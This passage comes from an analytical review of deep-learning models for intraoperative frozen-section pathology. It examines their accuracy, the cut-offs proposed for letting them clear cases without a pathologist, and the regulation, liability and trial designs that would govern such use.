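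A heatmap might help a pathologist decide whether to believe the model. In *Development and application of deep learning-based diagnostics for pathologic diagnosis*, Ahn, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave three pathologists a map of tumour and muscle that they could switch on and off while reading ten specimens of early stomach cancer, in permanent rather than frozen sections. The average time per specimen fell from 747 seconds without the map to 478 with it, but the pathologists used the map only in the second round, when they had already seen the slides. They had found the tumour in all ten specimens without help, so the study could not show whether the map improved detection.

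Ahn and colleagues trained their model on outlines that a pathologist had drawn, so a coloured area marks tissue that the model classified as tumour. Heatmaps based on attention weights, like those from CRISP, are harder to interpret, because even a benign slide has bright areas. Such a map could make a wrong label more persuasive. BRAVE's users saw a heatmap and did about as well as the model alone, while PulmoFoundation's users saw only a label and did ten points worse. The heatmap may not explain this difference, because BRAVE also displayed a probability, and the two studies used different organs and very different cases. A fair test would show pathologists the same frozen sections with and without the map.

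### Could pathologists lose the skill?

Pathologists who always see the AI's advice get less practice at diagnosing without it. The best-known evidence that this can affect performance comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Finding growths on a moving video is also a different skill from reading a slide.

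There is no comparable long-term study of frozen sections. In the lung study, the four pathologists who used AI in the first round scored 78.0% on frozen sections when they worked without it four weeks later. The four who had not yet used it scored 75.5%. One round of AI assistance did no obvious harm to unaided performance, but this is little evidence of what years of daily use would do.

The risk is probably greatest for trainees and junior pathologists, who gain the most from the advice but have not yet developed the judgement to overrule it. An experienced pathologist may lose some skill, but a junior who learns with the AI's label always visible might never acquire it. If a scanner or network fails during an operation, the surgeon will still need an answer from whoever is at the microscope.

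## Could some diagnoses go to the surgeon without a pathologist?

Three teams have proposed letting a model take over some frozen-section work when its score is very high or very low. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CRISP could handle the clearest positive and negative cases by itself. Xu and colleagues would use BRAVE to clear low-risk breast cases before a pathologist sees them. Guo and colleagues propose a smaller role for PulmoFoundation, which would let some lung cases skip a second pathologist's review while the first pathologist still signs every report. None of the studies is large enough to show that a result can safely go straight to the surgeon, and a pathologist does several things that a slide-reading model doesn't.

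### The rest of the pathologist's job

A pathologist, or a trained assistant in larger laboratories, has to choose which tissue to freeze before there is a slide to read. In the Iowa audit by Albright and colleagues, freezing the wrong piece caused 14 of the 48 major errors. A model that receives only the scanned slide cannot correct that choice.

The pathologist also checks whether the slide fits the other findings. Suppose a surgeon removes a lung nodule that looked solid on the CT scan, and the frozen slide shows only scar and normal air sacs. A model could correctly give that slide a very low score for cancer. A pathologist who knew about the scan would suspect that the slice had missed the nodule, and would cut deeper, freeze another piece or ask the surgeon for more tissue. The main weakness of any plan to let a model clear benign-looking cases is that a slide which missed the tumour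 can look as benign as one from a patient without a tumour.

The patient's history can change what a slide means. Earlier radiotherapy can make healthy cells look cancerous, and steroids can shrink a brain lymphoma before surgery. Liu and colleagues tested the value of clinical information by giving FOCUS, their brain-tumour model, the patient's age and the tumour's location. Its AUC improved in seven of ten diagnostic tasks, and its overall score across the levels of diagnosis rose by a modest 2.4 percentage points. A pathologist may also have the MRI, earlier biopsies and the surgeon's impression. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PulmoFoundation uses none of the clinical information that pathologists routinely combine with the slide.

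Pathologists can also defer a diagnosis. An AI system can be set up to do something similar, with a high cut-off for clear positives, a low one for clear negatives, and every case that scores in between sent to a pathologist. But the score reflects only how the tissue on the slide compares with the training slides, so it may be very high or very low even when there is too little tissue to represent the lesion, which is a common reason for pathologists to defer.

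A pathologist who is unsure between two diagnoses can also ask the surgeon whether the choice would change the operation. If it wouldn't, the exact diagnosis can wait. If one diagnosis would mean removing an organ, the pathologist can ask for another piece of tissue first. Software could do parts of this work, such as reading the request form or prompting for a deeper cut, but the three proposals don't include it.

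### CRISP and the clearest third of cases

Zhao and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the 2,071 patients in their prospective study. A CRISP score above 0.9956 counted as clearly positive and a score below 0.0044 as clearly negative. CRISP would diagnose the 571 clearly positive and 152 clearly negative patients, 34.9% of the total, without a pathologist. Pathologists would diagnose the other 1,348.

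The researchers describe this as a 34.9% cut in workload. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the clearest slides take the least time to read and someone would still have to choose the tissue and speak to the surgeon. The researchers also write that the scheme included 79.0% of positive cases, but that figure appears to be the share of sorted patients whom CRISP called positive (571 of 723). The study had 1,491 positive patients, and 571 is only 38% of that number.

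Zhao and colleagues call the cut-offs "predefined" but do not explain how they chose them. The lower cut-off, 0.0044, is 1 minus the upper one, 0.9956, so they had only one number to choose. They probably derived a number that exact from a set of scores. The test was fair if those scores came from earlier patients, but the result is too favourable if they came from the same 2,071 patients. The team also used the same cut-offs for all six tasks. Each task has its own final layer, so a score of 0.996 may not mean the same thing for a breast margin as for a thyroid nodule.

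The argument that this would be safe rests on two P values. Zhao and colleagues compared the original frozen-section reports with a combined workflow, in which CRISP took the clear cases and pathologists the rest, and found no significant difference in sensitivity (P = 0.60) or specificity (P = 1.00). A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a harmful one.

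McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two methods on the same patients, uses only the patients on whom the methods disagree. If the old reports caught three cancers that the new workflow missed, and the new workflow caught one that the old reports missed, the exact test gives P = 0.63. If those counts were nine and six, P would be 0.61. In both examples, the new workflow misses more cancers, but the difference is far from statistically significant. If the new workflow caused one needless operation and prevented none, P would be exactly 1.00.

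To show that the workflows are equally safe, the researchers would have needed to set a limit on the acceptable loss beforehand, then rule out a larger one. They set no limit. They also don't report how many errors occurred among the 723 patients, a number that would be far more useful to a surgeon than either P value.

The other labour-saving proposal, using CRISP to decide which patients need additional antibody stains, has a similar problem. Of the 2,071 patients, 510 needed these stains. Zhao and colleagues report that the model, with its cut-off set to catch 95% of positive patients, could have avoided 105 unnecessary tests, 74.5% of those in negative patients. These figures imply about 141 negative and 369 positive patients, so the model would miss about 18 positives. If the laboratory skipped the stains whenever CRISP's score was below the cut-off, about 123 patients would go without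 them, and roughly one in seven of those would have a positive final diagnosis.

### A faster route for lung cancers

The PulmoFoundation proposal applies only to cases that the model scores as malignant. Guo and colleagues decided in advance to require a positive predictive value of at least 99%. They tried different cut-offs on the 271 frozen-section patients in their prospective study and took the lowest one that met the requirement. The model was therefore bound to meet the target on those patients, and it would have to be tested on new patients to find out whether it would do so again.

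At that cut-off, 225 of the 271 cases (83.0%) could have skipped the second review. Of these, 223 were malignant and two were benign, a PPV of 99.1%. Calling every patient malignant would have given a PPV of 88.6%, because only 31 patients in the study had benign disease. The model wrongly selected two of those 31 to skip the review (6.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 21%).

The PPV depends heavily on the mix of patients. If another hospital used the same cut-off on 1,000 patients, half of them with benign disease, and the model performed equally well on each group, it would fast-track about 465 malignant and 32 benign cases. The PPV would fall to 93.5%, well below the required 99%, and about one fast-tracked case in 15 would be benign.

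Guo and colleagues estimate that their hospital could avoid about 1,350 second reviews a year. If the PPV held at 99.1%, about 12 of those reviews would have been of benign lesions. The first pathologist would still read all 12 slides and should catch some of the mistakes. But in the reader study, pathologists who saw a wrong answer from this model usually ended up agreeing with it, so the first pathologist may not be much of an independent check.

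Fast-tracking clear cancers is also questionable, because a second reader is most valuable where a mistake is irreversible, such as needlessly removing a lobe. Clear cancers are probably the easiest cases to agree on, which is a reasonable argument for giving them less attention. But a hospital short of pathologists might do better to drop second reviews of clearly benign results instead.

### Clearing benign breast cases

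Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and used BRAVE to rule cancer out. They set the cut-off using earlier patients and applied it unchanged to 107 new breast frozen-section cases, 25 of them malignant. This is a better test than choosing the cut-off using the same patients it is tested on.

According to the abstract, BRAVE excluded 70.1% of negative cases with an NPV of 0.973. In the detailed results, however, 70.1% is the share of all cases (75 of 107). Two of those 75 patients had cancer, so BRAVE would have wrongly cleared 2 of the 25 women with cancer (8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 26%).

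That isn't necessarily worse than what pathologists achieve. At the Indian cancer centre, frozen-section reports missed 8 of 82 positive cases, although those cases came from many organs. A missed breast cancer would also show up on the permanent section, so most of these women could have a second operation. But Xu and colleagues present these as the safest cases, and a pathologist who never sees the slide can't catch the two mistakes.

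BRAVE's cut-off for ruling out cancer in breast frozen sections is surprisingly high, at 0.961, compared with 0.011 to 0.020 for its other rule-out tasks in the prospective study. If a higher score indicates cancer in every task, the laboratory would clear a breast slide that scored 0.95. The cut-off is probably this high because it was chosen to avoid ruling out any cancers in the test set. If every cancer in a small test set happens to score above 0.96, this rule can put the cut-off just below the lowest of those scores, and a new cancer that scores slightly lower would be missed.

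Results at other hospitals suggest that this did happen. The same cut-off cleared 1,062 past cases there, and the reported predictive values imply 12 missed cancers:

| Hospitals | Cases cleared | Cancers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set, used to choose the cut-off | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| Hospital H4 | 853 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Hospitals H12 and H16 | 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Hospital H15 | 116 | 7 | 6.0% |
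| New patients | 75 | 2 | 2.7% |

The error rate at H15 was more than ten times the rate at H4, so surgeons at H15 would have learned very little about their own patients from the 1.1% average across hospitals.

BRAVE's results on lymph nodes varied even more. At the cut-off for that task, the model cleared 447 of 653 cases from outside the original hospital, with an NPV of 0.922, which means it missed about 35 metastases. The two hospitals that Xu and colleagues list separately account for 494 of the cases but only 11 of the misses. That leaves about 24 misses among the 128 cases the model cleared from the remaining 159, or nearly one in five. Before using a cut-off, each hospital would need to test it on slides from enough of its own cases to get a reliable result.

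### How many error-free cases are enough?

A model that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

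| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 68, the number that BRAVE cleared in its internal test | 4.4%, or 1 in 23 |
| 152, the number that CRISP called clearly negative | 2.0%, or 1 in 51 |
| 723, all the cases that CRISP would handle | 0.4%, or 1 in 241 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The CRISP rows are based on the model making no errors, which the published results don't establish. For BRAVE's 68 cases, Xu and colleagues reported an NPV of 1.000, with a confidence interval from 1.000 to 1.000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.4% for the error rate. The rate in new patients was 2.7%, but at H15 it was 6.0%, above the limit. The rule applies only to similar patients, and only if the researchers fix the cut-off before counting the errors, whereas here they chose the cut-off so that there would be no errors.

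An error rate below 0.1% is a demanding target, but at the Mayo Clinic in 1993, only about 0.1% of frozen-section cases involved an error that might have affected treatment. A model that handles only the clearest cases ought to do at least that well. Showing that it does would take about 3,000 consecutive cases without an error. With one error, it would take about 4,750 cases, and with two, about 6,300.

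CRISP sorted 723 of 2,071 patients, so at that rate a study would need about 8,600 patients to produce 3,000 sorted cases. Recruiting them at the pace of the Guangzhou study would take between two and three years, and most of the sorted cases would be positive. Collecting 3,000 clearly negative cases would require about 41,000 patients. Several hospitals could reach that number together, but they would have to report their results separately, because a safe average could hide poor results at another hospital like H15.

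Hospitals could also accept a higher error rate where mistakes are easy to repair. A 1% risk of a second breast operation might be acceptable in exchange for a shorter anaesthetic, but the same risk of needlessly losing a lobe of the lung probably would not be. In either case, the target should be based on how accurately pathologists diagnose the same clear cases. Their average accuracy on all cases is too low a standard, because it includes the difficult slides that the model would pass on to them.

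### The 2020 brain-tumour trial

The idea of comparing a model working alone with a pathologist during surgery predates current foundation models. *Near Real-Time Intraoperative Brain Tumor Diagnosis* (Hollon, Pandian and colleagues, 2020) tested Raman imaging of fresh tissue combined with a neural network trained on more than 2.5 million images from 415 patients. The system gave a diagnosis in under 150 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for conventional slides.

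The trial enrolled 278 patients at three American hospitals. A pathologist read one part of each specimen in the laboratory in the usual way, and the network classified Raman images of the other part. The network was right in 94.6% of patients (about 15 errors) and the pathologists in 93.9% (about 17 errors). The researchers had decided beforehand how much loss of accuracy would be acceptable, and the network stayed within that limit. The two methods made their mistakes on different patients, so a pathologist who also had the network's answer might have avoided many of them.

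This is better evidence for a model working alone than any of the sorting results, because it compares the model directly with current practice on new patients. But the researchers excluded visibly poor specimens, for example because of blood or dead tissue, and rare tumours that the software flagged as unlike its training cases. Someone has to handle those cases in an ordinary operation. The surgeons also continued to act on the conventional diagnosis, so the trial did not test what happens when no pathologist is involved.

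Later work has mostly applied AI to new questions. In 2023, Hollon, Jiang and colleagues described DeepGlioma, which predicts the main genetic changes used to classify gliomas. It averaged 93.3% accuracy in 153 patients and took less than 90 seconds. Reinecke and colleagues followed with RapidLymphoma, which distinguished brain lymphoma from other conditions with a balanced accuracy of about 98% in 160 patients. FastGlioma, from the same line of research, checks for tumour left at the edge of the surgical cavity. All three provide information that a pathologist can't easily get from an ordinary frozen section, which is a stronger reason to use them than replacing the pathologist.

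### The case for leaving the pathologist out

One argument for bypassing the pathologist is that a pathologist's review can make a good model's results worse, as it did in the PulmoFoundation reader study. Liu and colleagues gave brain frozen sections to six neuropathologists, with and without FOCUS. In a random set of cases, FOCUS alone identified the broad tumour category a surgeon would need 86.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for unaided senior pathologists and 70.2% for junior pathologists using FOCUS. In a separate set of lymphoma cases, FOCUS detected 96.3% of the lymphomas, compared with 91.4% for the seniors and 94.7% for the juniors using FOCUS.

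If the same held during surgery, requiring a human check would deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis. But these readers judged stored slides that already contained suitable tissue, and much of a pathologist's value is in noticing when tissue is unsuitable. A pathologist could also catch some of the false alarms that FOCUS raised in the lymphoma test.

Speed is a weaker argument. Xu and colleagues write that in their hospitals, the pathologist's review sometimes takes up a third to a half of the surgeon's wait. Removing it from a 20-minute wait would save seven to ten minutes, but the scanner and model would add back two or three.

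The case for sending diagnoses straight to the surgeon is strongest where no pathologist is available. Many countries in sub-Saharan Africa have fewer than one pathologist for every 500,000 people. A surgeon there may have to judge a tumour by eye or wait weeks for a permanent section, so the model should be compared with those alternatives rather than with an expert.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with suspicious masses, 200 have cancer. Without frozen sections, a cautious surgeon removes only the mass and operates again on all 200 when the permanent section shows cancer. If the surgeon instead acts on a model with 90% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity, the figures for CRISP at its stricter cut-off, 180 patients avoid a second operation, but 22 patients with benign disease have unnecessary cancer surgery. That is eight second operations avoided for each irreversible mistake.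 Many surgeons would refuse that trade where patients can return easily, but they might reasonably accept it where most patients could never afford to come back.

Using the model requires a cryostat, a technician who can operate it and a slide scanner, and a hospital without a pathologist may lack these too. A laboratory somewhere also has to prepare permanent sections, because the model's errors would otherwise go undetected.

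### Remote reading

A hospital equipped to run a model can usually send the same scanned slide to a pathologist elsewhere. *The Role of Digital Pathology in Optimizing the Quality and Timeliness* (2026) points to the time and money that pathologists spend travelling to remote sites to read frozen sections. Scanning would save most of that time and money.

Remote reading also has a longer record than AI. *Primary Frozen Section Diagnosis by Robotic Microscopy and Virtual Slide Telepathology* (Evans, Chetty and colleagues, 2009) described several years of routine use in Toronto, where pathologists at one hospital read frozen sections for another. They first used a remote-controlled microscope and later whole-slide images. Diagnoses were about 98% accurate, and pathologists deferred about 8% of cases. With whole-slide images, a single block took about 16 minutes, no slower than at many on-site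 services. Most of the cases came from brain surgery, so the results may not apply to large specimens, where choosing which tissue to examine is harder.

A remote pathologist can't feel the specimen but can look at it by video, tell an assistant where to cut and speak to the surgeon, which is most of the work that a model doesn't do. The drawbacks are practical, such as a poor internet connection, licensing across borders or a shortage of pathologists willing to be on call for several hospitals.

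AI and remote reading would work well together. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model would call 202 positive. If a remote pathologist checked only those before the surgeon did anything irreversible, the service would need about a fifth as many urgent readings as if it read every case, and most of the 22 false alarms would probably be caught. The 20 missed cancers would still be missed during surgery, but the permanent section would reveal them, and those patients would be no worse off than without a frozen section. For a hospital with no pathologist, this looks like a better first step than letting the model decide alone.

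### What the rules allow

In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device even if a doctor reviews its output. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis, made by Philips, but not for use with frozen sections. In 2021 it authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI product for finding cancer on pathology slides. Paige Prostate assists pathologists with permanent sections of prostate biopsies, and most of the pathology AI that the FDA authorised over the next few years was also for the prostate. Zhao and colleagues list regulatory compliance among the steps remaining for CRISP.

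Federal laboratory rules also require a qualified person, normally a pathologist, to sign each tissue report, and the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise any electronic signature. A model can't meet that requirement. Federal officials do allow pathologists to review digital slides remotely under certain conditions. The College of American Pathologists advises laboratories to validate digital reading on at least 60 cases for each type of use, counting frozen sections as a separate use. If 60 cases produced no disagreements, the error rate could still be 5%, by the rule of three. Sixty cases may be enough to check a scanner that a pathologist will use, but they are far too few to validate a model working alone.

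In 2012, the FDA approved MarginProbe, a device that gives surgeons a cancer reading directly. The surgeon touches the electrical probe to the surface of tissue removed from the breast, and it gives a positive or negative result. In the trial by Schnabel, Boolbol and colleagues (2014), its specificity was only 46%, so more than half of clear margins gave a false alarm. The FDA approved it for use alongside ordinary pathology, not as a replacement. It is therefore a precedent for giving surgeons extra information, even if rather inaccurate, but not for skipping the pathologist's report.

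The European Union's rules on diagnostic devices put cancer-diagnosis software in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an outside body must assess it before sale. Hospitals can build and use their own software under a limited exemption. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them. Medical devices originally had until August 2027 to comply, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the deadline to August 2028. The Act doesn't require a pathologist to confirm each result. National law determines who may make a diagnosis, generally a doctor.

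European data-protection law could also matter, because it restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. Having a surgeon make the final choice may not satisfy that rule. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Nobody has yet applied that reasoning to a frozen section, but a surgeon who removes an organ because of a model's score, with no other diagnosis, would be relying on the score in a similar way.

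China generally places AI that advises on a diagnosis in its highest device class if the algorithm is new. The country's 2009 guideline for pathology departments allows only doctors of at least intermediate rank with five years' experience reading slides to issue rapid intraoperative reports. Rules from 2022 on internet medicine forbid AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment. The hospitals that developed CRISP, BRAVE and PulmoFoundation are in China, so under these rules they could not simply let the models issue reports.

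### Who is liable for a wrong result?

When a pathologist signs a report, an injured patient can hold the pathologist responsible, and the usual question is whether the pathologist took reasonable care. If a model's result goes straight to the surgeon, the patient might claim against the surgeon for relying on the result, the hospital for installing the model or the manufacturer for selling a defective product.

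In the United States, the surgeon and hospital would still be subject to ordinary negligence law. A surgeon who used a product outside its authorised purpose would find that decision harder to defend. Claims against the manufacturer depend partly on how the product reached the market. The Supreme Court has held that approval through the FDA's strictest process blocks many state-law claims, but the more common clearance route gives manufacturers much less protection.

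The EU has made it easier to claim against manufacturers. Its new product-liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law. In China, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim against the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that wasn't at fault can recover the money from the manufacturer.

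A patient whose cancer the model missed might have no successful claim against anyone. A manufacturer that had disclosed its model's 95% sensitivity could argue that the cancer was one of the 5% the model was expected to miss, so the error was not a defect. A surgeon who followed the instructions could argue that the care was reasonable. A hospital that wanted to use a model without a pathologist would need to agree beforehand with its insurer and the manufacturer on who would compensate such a patient. It would also have to tell patients before surgery that no pathologist would read the slide during the operation.

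## What evidence should come before AI changes an operation?

As of late 2026, no one appears to have registered or reported a trial in which a frozen-section model's output could change an operation. Researchers have tested the models on stored slides, in reader studies and on new patients whose surgeons never saw the output. Those studies should come first, because they put nobody at risk and expose many bad models, but they can't show what happens when a surgeon acts on the output.

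### From stored slides to patients

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored slides from the hospital that supplied the training slides | Whether the model can find the disease at all | Whether it depends on that hospital's stains and scanner |
| Stored slides from other hospitals | Whether accuracy survives a change of laboratory | Failed scans, delays and changes in the mix of patients |
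| Reader study | Whether pathologists diagnose better with the advice | How they use it while a surgeon waits |
| Observational prospective study | Accuracy on patients as they arrive | Whether anyone would act on the output, and with what result |
| Trial in which the output reaches the operating team | How many operations change, and in which direction | Whether the changes help |
| Trial that measures patient outcomes | Whether patients have fewer reoperations, better function or less recurrence | Other hospitals and later versions of the model |

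The middle steps can come in either order, but a team should have both a reader study and an observational prospective study before a surgeon acts on the model. The main frozen-section systems have got this far:

| System | Other hospitals | Reader study on frozen sections | Later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | Yes | None reported | 2,071 at one hospital |
| PulmoFoundation | Yes | 8 pathologists | 271 at one hospital |
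| BRAVE | Yes | 8 pathologists | 107 breast-lump and 128 margin cases |
| FOCUS | Yes | 6 neuropathologists | Yes |

Xu and colleagues came closest to planning the steps in advance. They fixed BRAVE's cut-offs on past cases before trying them on new ones, and also ran a reader study. The thyroid model by Wang and colleagues is still on the first step, and its slides come from a single hospital. GAS, the image-redrawing system in *An end-to-end multifunctional AI platform for intraoperative diagnosis*, is harder to place because its prospective study showed improved confidence but not accuracy.

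Professional guidance doesn't fill the gap. When Dintzis and colleagues prepared the College of American Pathologists' 2026 guideline on diagnostic error, they asked whether AI makes errors more or less common, but their recommendations cover case review and don't mention AI.

### What the trial registers contain

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis*, a copy of the American registry's entry NCT07408167, describes a randomised trial that Nanfang Hospital plans to run with 60 pathologists and 2,000 patients. Pathologists will diagnose cases with and without an AI model. The entry covers all kinds of disease and does not mention frozen sections.

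Syfrah (2026), another site that republishes registry entries, lists the main outcome as the AUC, followed by reading time and confidence. No outcome concerns surgery, so the trial is a large reader study. It is due to end in December 2029. One good feature is that the investigators will test separately whether AI helps junior pathologists and whether senior ones do no worse with it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement* describes a similar trial in stomach cancer from the same hospital.

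The reader study of PulmoFoundation was also registered, and Syfrah (2025) reproduces the entry. The hospital described the study as observational and planned to divide the slides at random among the model alone, pathologists alone and pathologists with the model. In the study that Guo and colleagues published, every pathologist read every case both with and without the model. This is a more efficient comparison, but the change of plan deserves an explanation.

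The newest entry that does concern frozen sections is an observational study, which requires no change to anyone's care. According to Tundra Space's *Development and Validation of an AI Foundation Model for Frozen-Section Pathology*, Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou began the study of 33,000 participants in April 2026, combining past cases with new patients from several hospitals. Its main outcome is again the AUC, and its listed outcomes don't include a comparison with the pathologists' own frozen-section reports.

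### A margin device that did reach the surgeon

The nearest completed precedent is Claire, an imaging system from the Toronto company Perimeter Medical Imaging AI. It scans a freshly removed breast lump with optical coherence tomography instead of using frozen sections, and its software marks suspicious spots for the surgeon. The FDA approved it in March 2026 for use alongside ordinary margin checks.

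The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026) describes the trial at 11 American sites that supported the device's approval. Surgeons first finished the operation in their usual way, including taking any extra slices (shaves) they wanted from the cavity wall. In nearly all cases, they learned whether the patient was in the device group only after they had done this. If she was, they studied the scans and could take more tissue. The pathologists who later examined the tissue didn't know which group she was in.

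Of the 206 women in the main analysis, 35 still had cancer at a margin when the surgeon would normally have stopped, and 28 had it after the surgeon used the device. This reduction of seven women (3.4%) exceeded the trial's target, which was only 1%. But 67 women had at least one needless shave because of the device.

The trial had a randomised control group, but the main analysis left it out and compared each woman's margins before and after the device was used. This comparison can show a benefit or no effect, but never harm, because taking more tissue can only clear positive margins. Even shaves taken at random would have cleared a few. Surgeons using the device judged 121 margins to be positive, and 16 of them were. Since 65 of the 1,335 margins contained cancer, 121 chosen at random would have included about six. Surgeons using the device therefore found nearly three times as many as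 expected by chance, but they missed 49 margins that contained cancer.

At its more sensitive setting, the software marked 55 of the 65 diseased margins, but it also marked nearly three-quarters of the clear ones. Surgeons must have passed over at least 39 diseased margins that this setting would have marked. A study of the software alone, using stored images, would have reported a sensitivity of about 86% and could not have shown that the surgeons' decisions in the operating room had a sensitivity of 25%.

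The FDA summary reports later breast operations only for the device group, in which 20 of the 206 women had one, so it doesn't show whether the device spared anyone a second operation.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm that costs a thin slice of breast is much less serious than one that costs the armpit nodes. Net benefit is a way of scoring a test that takes this into account:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

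TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and p is the lowest probability of cancer at which the surgeon would act. A surgeon who would act at 20% accepts four needless procedures for each cancer found. At that threshold, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive. If the surgeon would act only at 80%, each false positive offsets four true positives.

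Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model with 95% sensitivity and 80.9% specificity, CRISP's figures in its prospective study, finds 190 of them and raises about 153 false alarms. A reader with 88% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity finds 176 and raises 4 false alarms. The actions in the table are only illustrations, because surgeons and patients will differ over p.

| p | Possible action | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of the reader |
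|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Cut deeper into the frozen block | 0.182 | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | Take one more thin slice at a margin | 0.152 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | Remove a larger piece of tissue | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| 0.8 | Remove a group of lymph nodes | −0.421 | 0.160 |

Doing nothing for anyone scores zero. The model is therefore useful for deciding whether to cut an extra slice, at least where no pathologist is available, but using it to order dissections would be much worse than doing none. The reader is the better guide to both decisions. The model does better than the reader only when p is below about 0.09, because it finds 14 more cancers but raises about 149 more false alarms. For a deeper cut into tissue that is already in the laboratory, p could easily be that low.

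Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is higher than p, so it is easy to check against what surgeons already do. In the Claire trial, 13% of the margins that surgeons called positive with the device contained cancer, compared with 11% when they used their usual methods alone. These surgeons were evidently willing to take a shave for about a one-in-nine chance of finding cancer, and by that standard the device's extra shaves were reasonable.

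Guo and colleagues calculated PulmoFoundation's net benefit on lung biopsies and found it positive across the values of p they considered relevant. As is usual, they compared the model with treating everyone and treating no one. For frozen sections, the comparison also needs to include the pathologist's report, which the model would supplement or replace.

The formula also counts every cancer found as an equal benefit, which is often untrue of small deposits in the armpit nodes.

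### How many patients would a fair comparison need?

Before a model takes over any reading, researchers should rule out an unacceptable loss of sensitivity compared with pathologists. This is called a non-inferiority test. In a paired design, the model and the pathologist both read every case. The number of positive cases needed is about:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × d/δ²

Here δ is the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity, and d is the share of positive cases in which one reader finds the cancer and the other doesn't. For a one-sided error of 2.5% and 90% power, the normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 1.28, and the square of their sum is 10.51. If the two readers disagree on 5% of positive cases and the acceptable loss is two percentage points, N, the number of positive cases needed, is 10.51 × 0.05/0.0004, or about 1,314. If 30% of patients have cancer, the study needs 4,380 patients.

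| Disagreement | Largest acceptable loss | Positive cases | Patients, if 30% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 211 | 704 |
| 5% | 2 points | 1,314 | 4,380 |
| 10% | 2 points | 2,627 | 8,757 |
| 5% | 1 point | 5,254 | 17,514 |

The formula assumes that the two readers have the same true sensitivity, so a slightly worse model would need more cases. It also counts patients rather than slides, because two slices of the same tumour aren't independent tests. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had 4,143 frozen sections from 2,071 patients.

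The CRISP study had 1,491 positive patients, enough for the 1,314-case test if Zhao and colleagues had set a limit in advance. But those patients were spread over six tasks, and only 49 had a positive sentinel node. The study at Sun Yat-sen Memorial could be large enough to test several tasks separately if enough of its 33,000 participants are new patients and the investigators add the pathologists' reports as a comparison.

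The same 4,380 patients would include 3,066 without cancer. If the readers disagreed on 2% of the patients without cancer, about 2,100 such patients would be enough to rule out a one-point loss of specificity. The stricter limit is appropriate because false positives are the errors that surgeons can't undo.

Researchers also have to keep the two readings separate. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for judging studies that compare two tests. One of its criteria is whether the people interpreting one test were unaware of the other's result.

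### A trial for margins

Breast-conserving surgery would suit a trial of AI-assisted margin assessment, because second operations are fairly common and happen within months. The trial should avoid hospitals like the Mayo Clinic, where only 3% of patients return for a second operation, leaving a model little to improve.

Only the pathologist would see the model's output, and only after reading the slides and recording a result. The pathologist would then telephone a single report saying which wall of the cavity, if any, needs more tissue. Recording the first reading takes seconds, and the record would later show which operations the model's output had changed.

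A trial would mainly compare pathologists who use a model with pathologists who read the same number of frozen slides without one. A third group of patients should have no frozen sections, only routine shaves of every wall of the surgical cavity, which may work just as well.

A computer would assign each patient to a group after the surgeon had removed the lump, so that the assignment couldn't influence the first cut. Pathologists might apply some of what they learned from the model to patients in the other groups. That would make the model look less useful than it is, but the effect should be small.

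The main outcome would be another breast operation within six months because of a margin. In the Claire trial's device group, about 10% of women had further breast surgery. To detect a fall from 10% to 7% with 90% power, the trial would need about 1,800 women in each of three groups, or 5,400 in all. Investigators should also add up the tissue each woman loses over all her operations, record operating time, ask women about the appearance and comfort of the breast after a year, and follow recurrences through cancer registries. The NeuroSAFE trial in prostate surgery detected a difference in function with about 400 patients.

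An independent committee would review the results after one-third and two-thirds of the patients. It would stop the trial if the AI group had clearly more reoperations or tissue loss. The threshold would be strict, such as P < 0.001, so that an early chance difference didn't end the trial. The hospital should also switch the model off, without waiting for the committee, if scans repeatedly fail or the wait for a result exceeds an agreed limit.

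### A trial for lymph nodes

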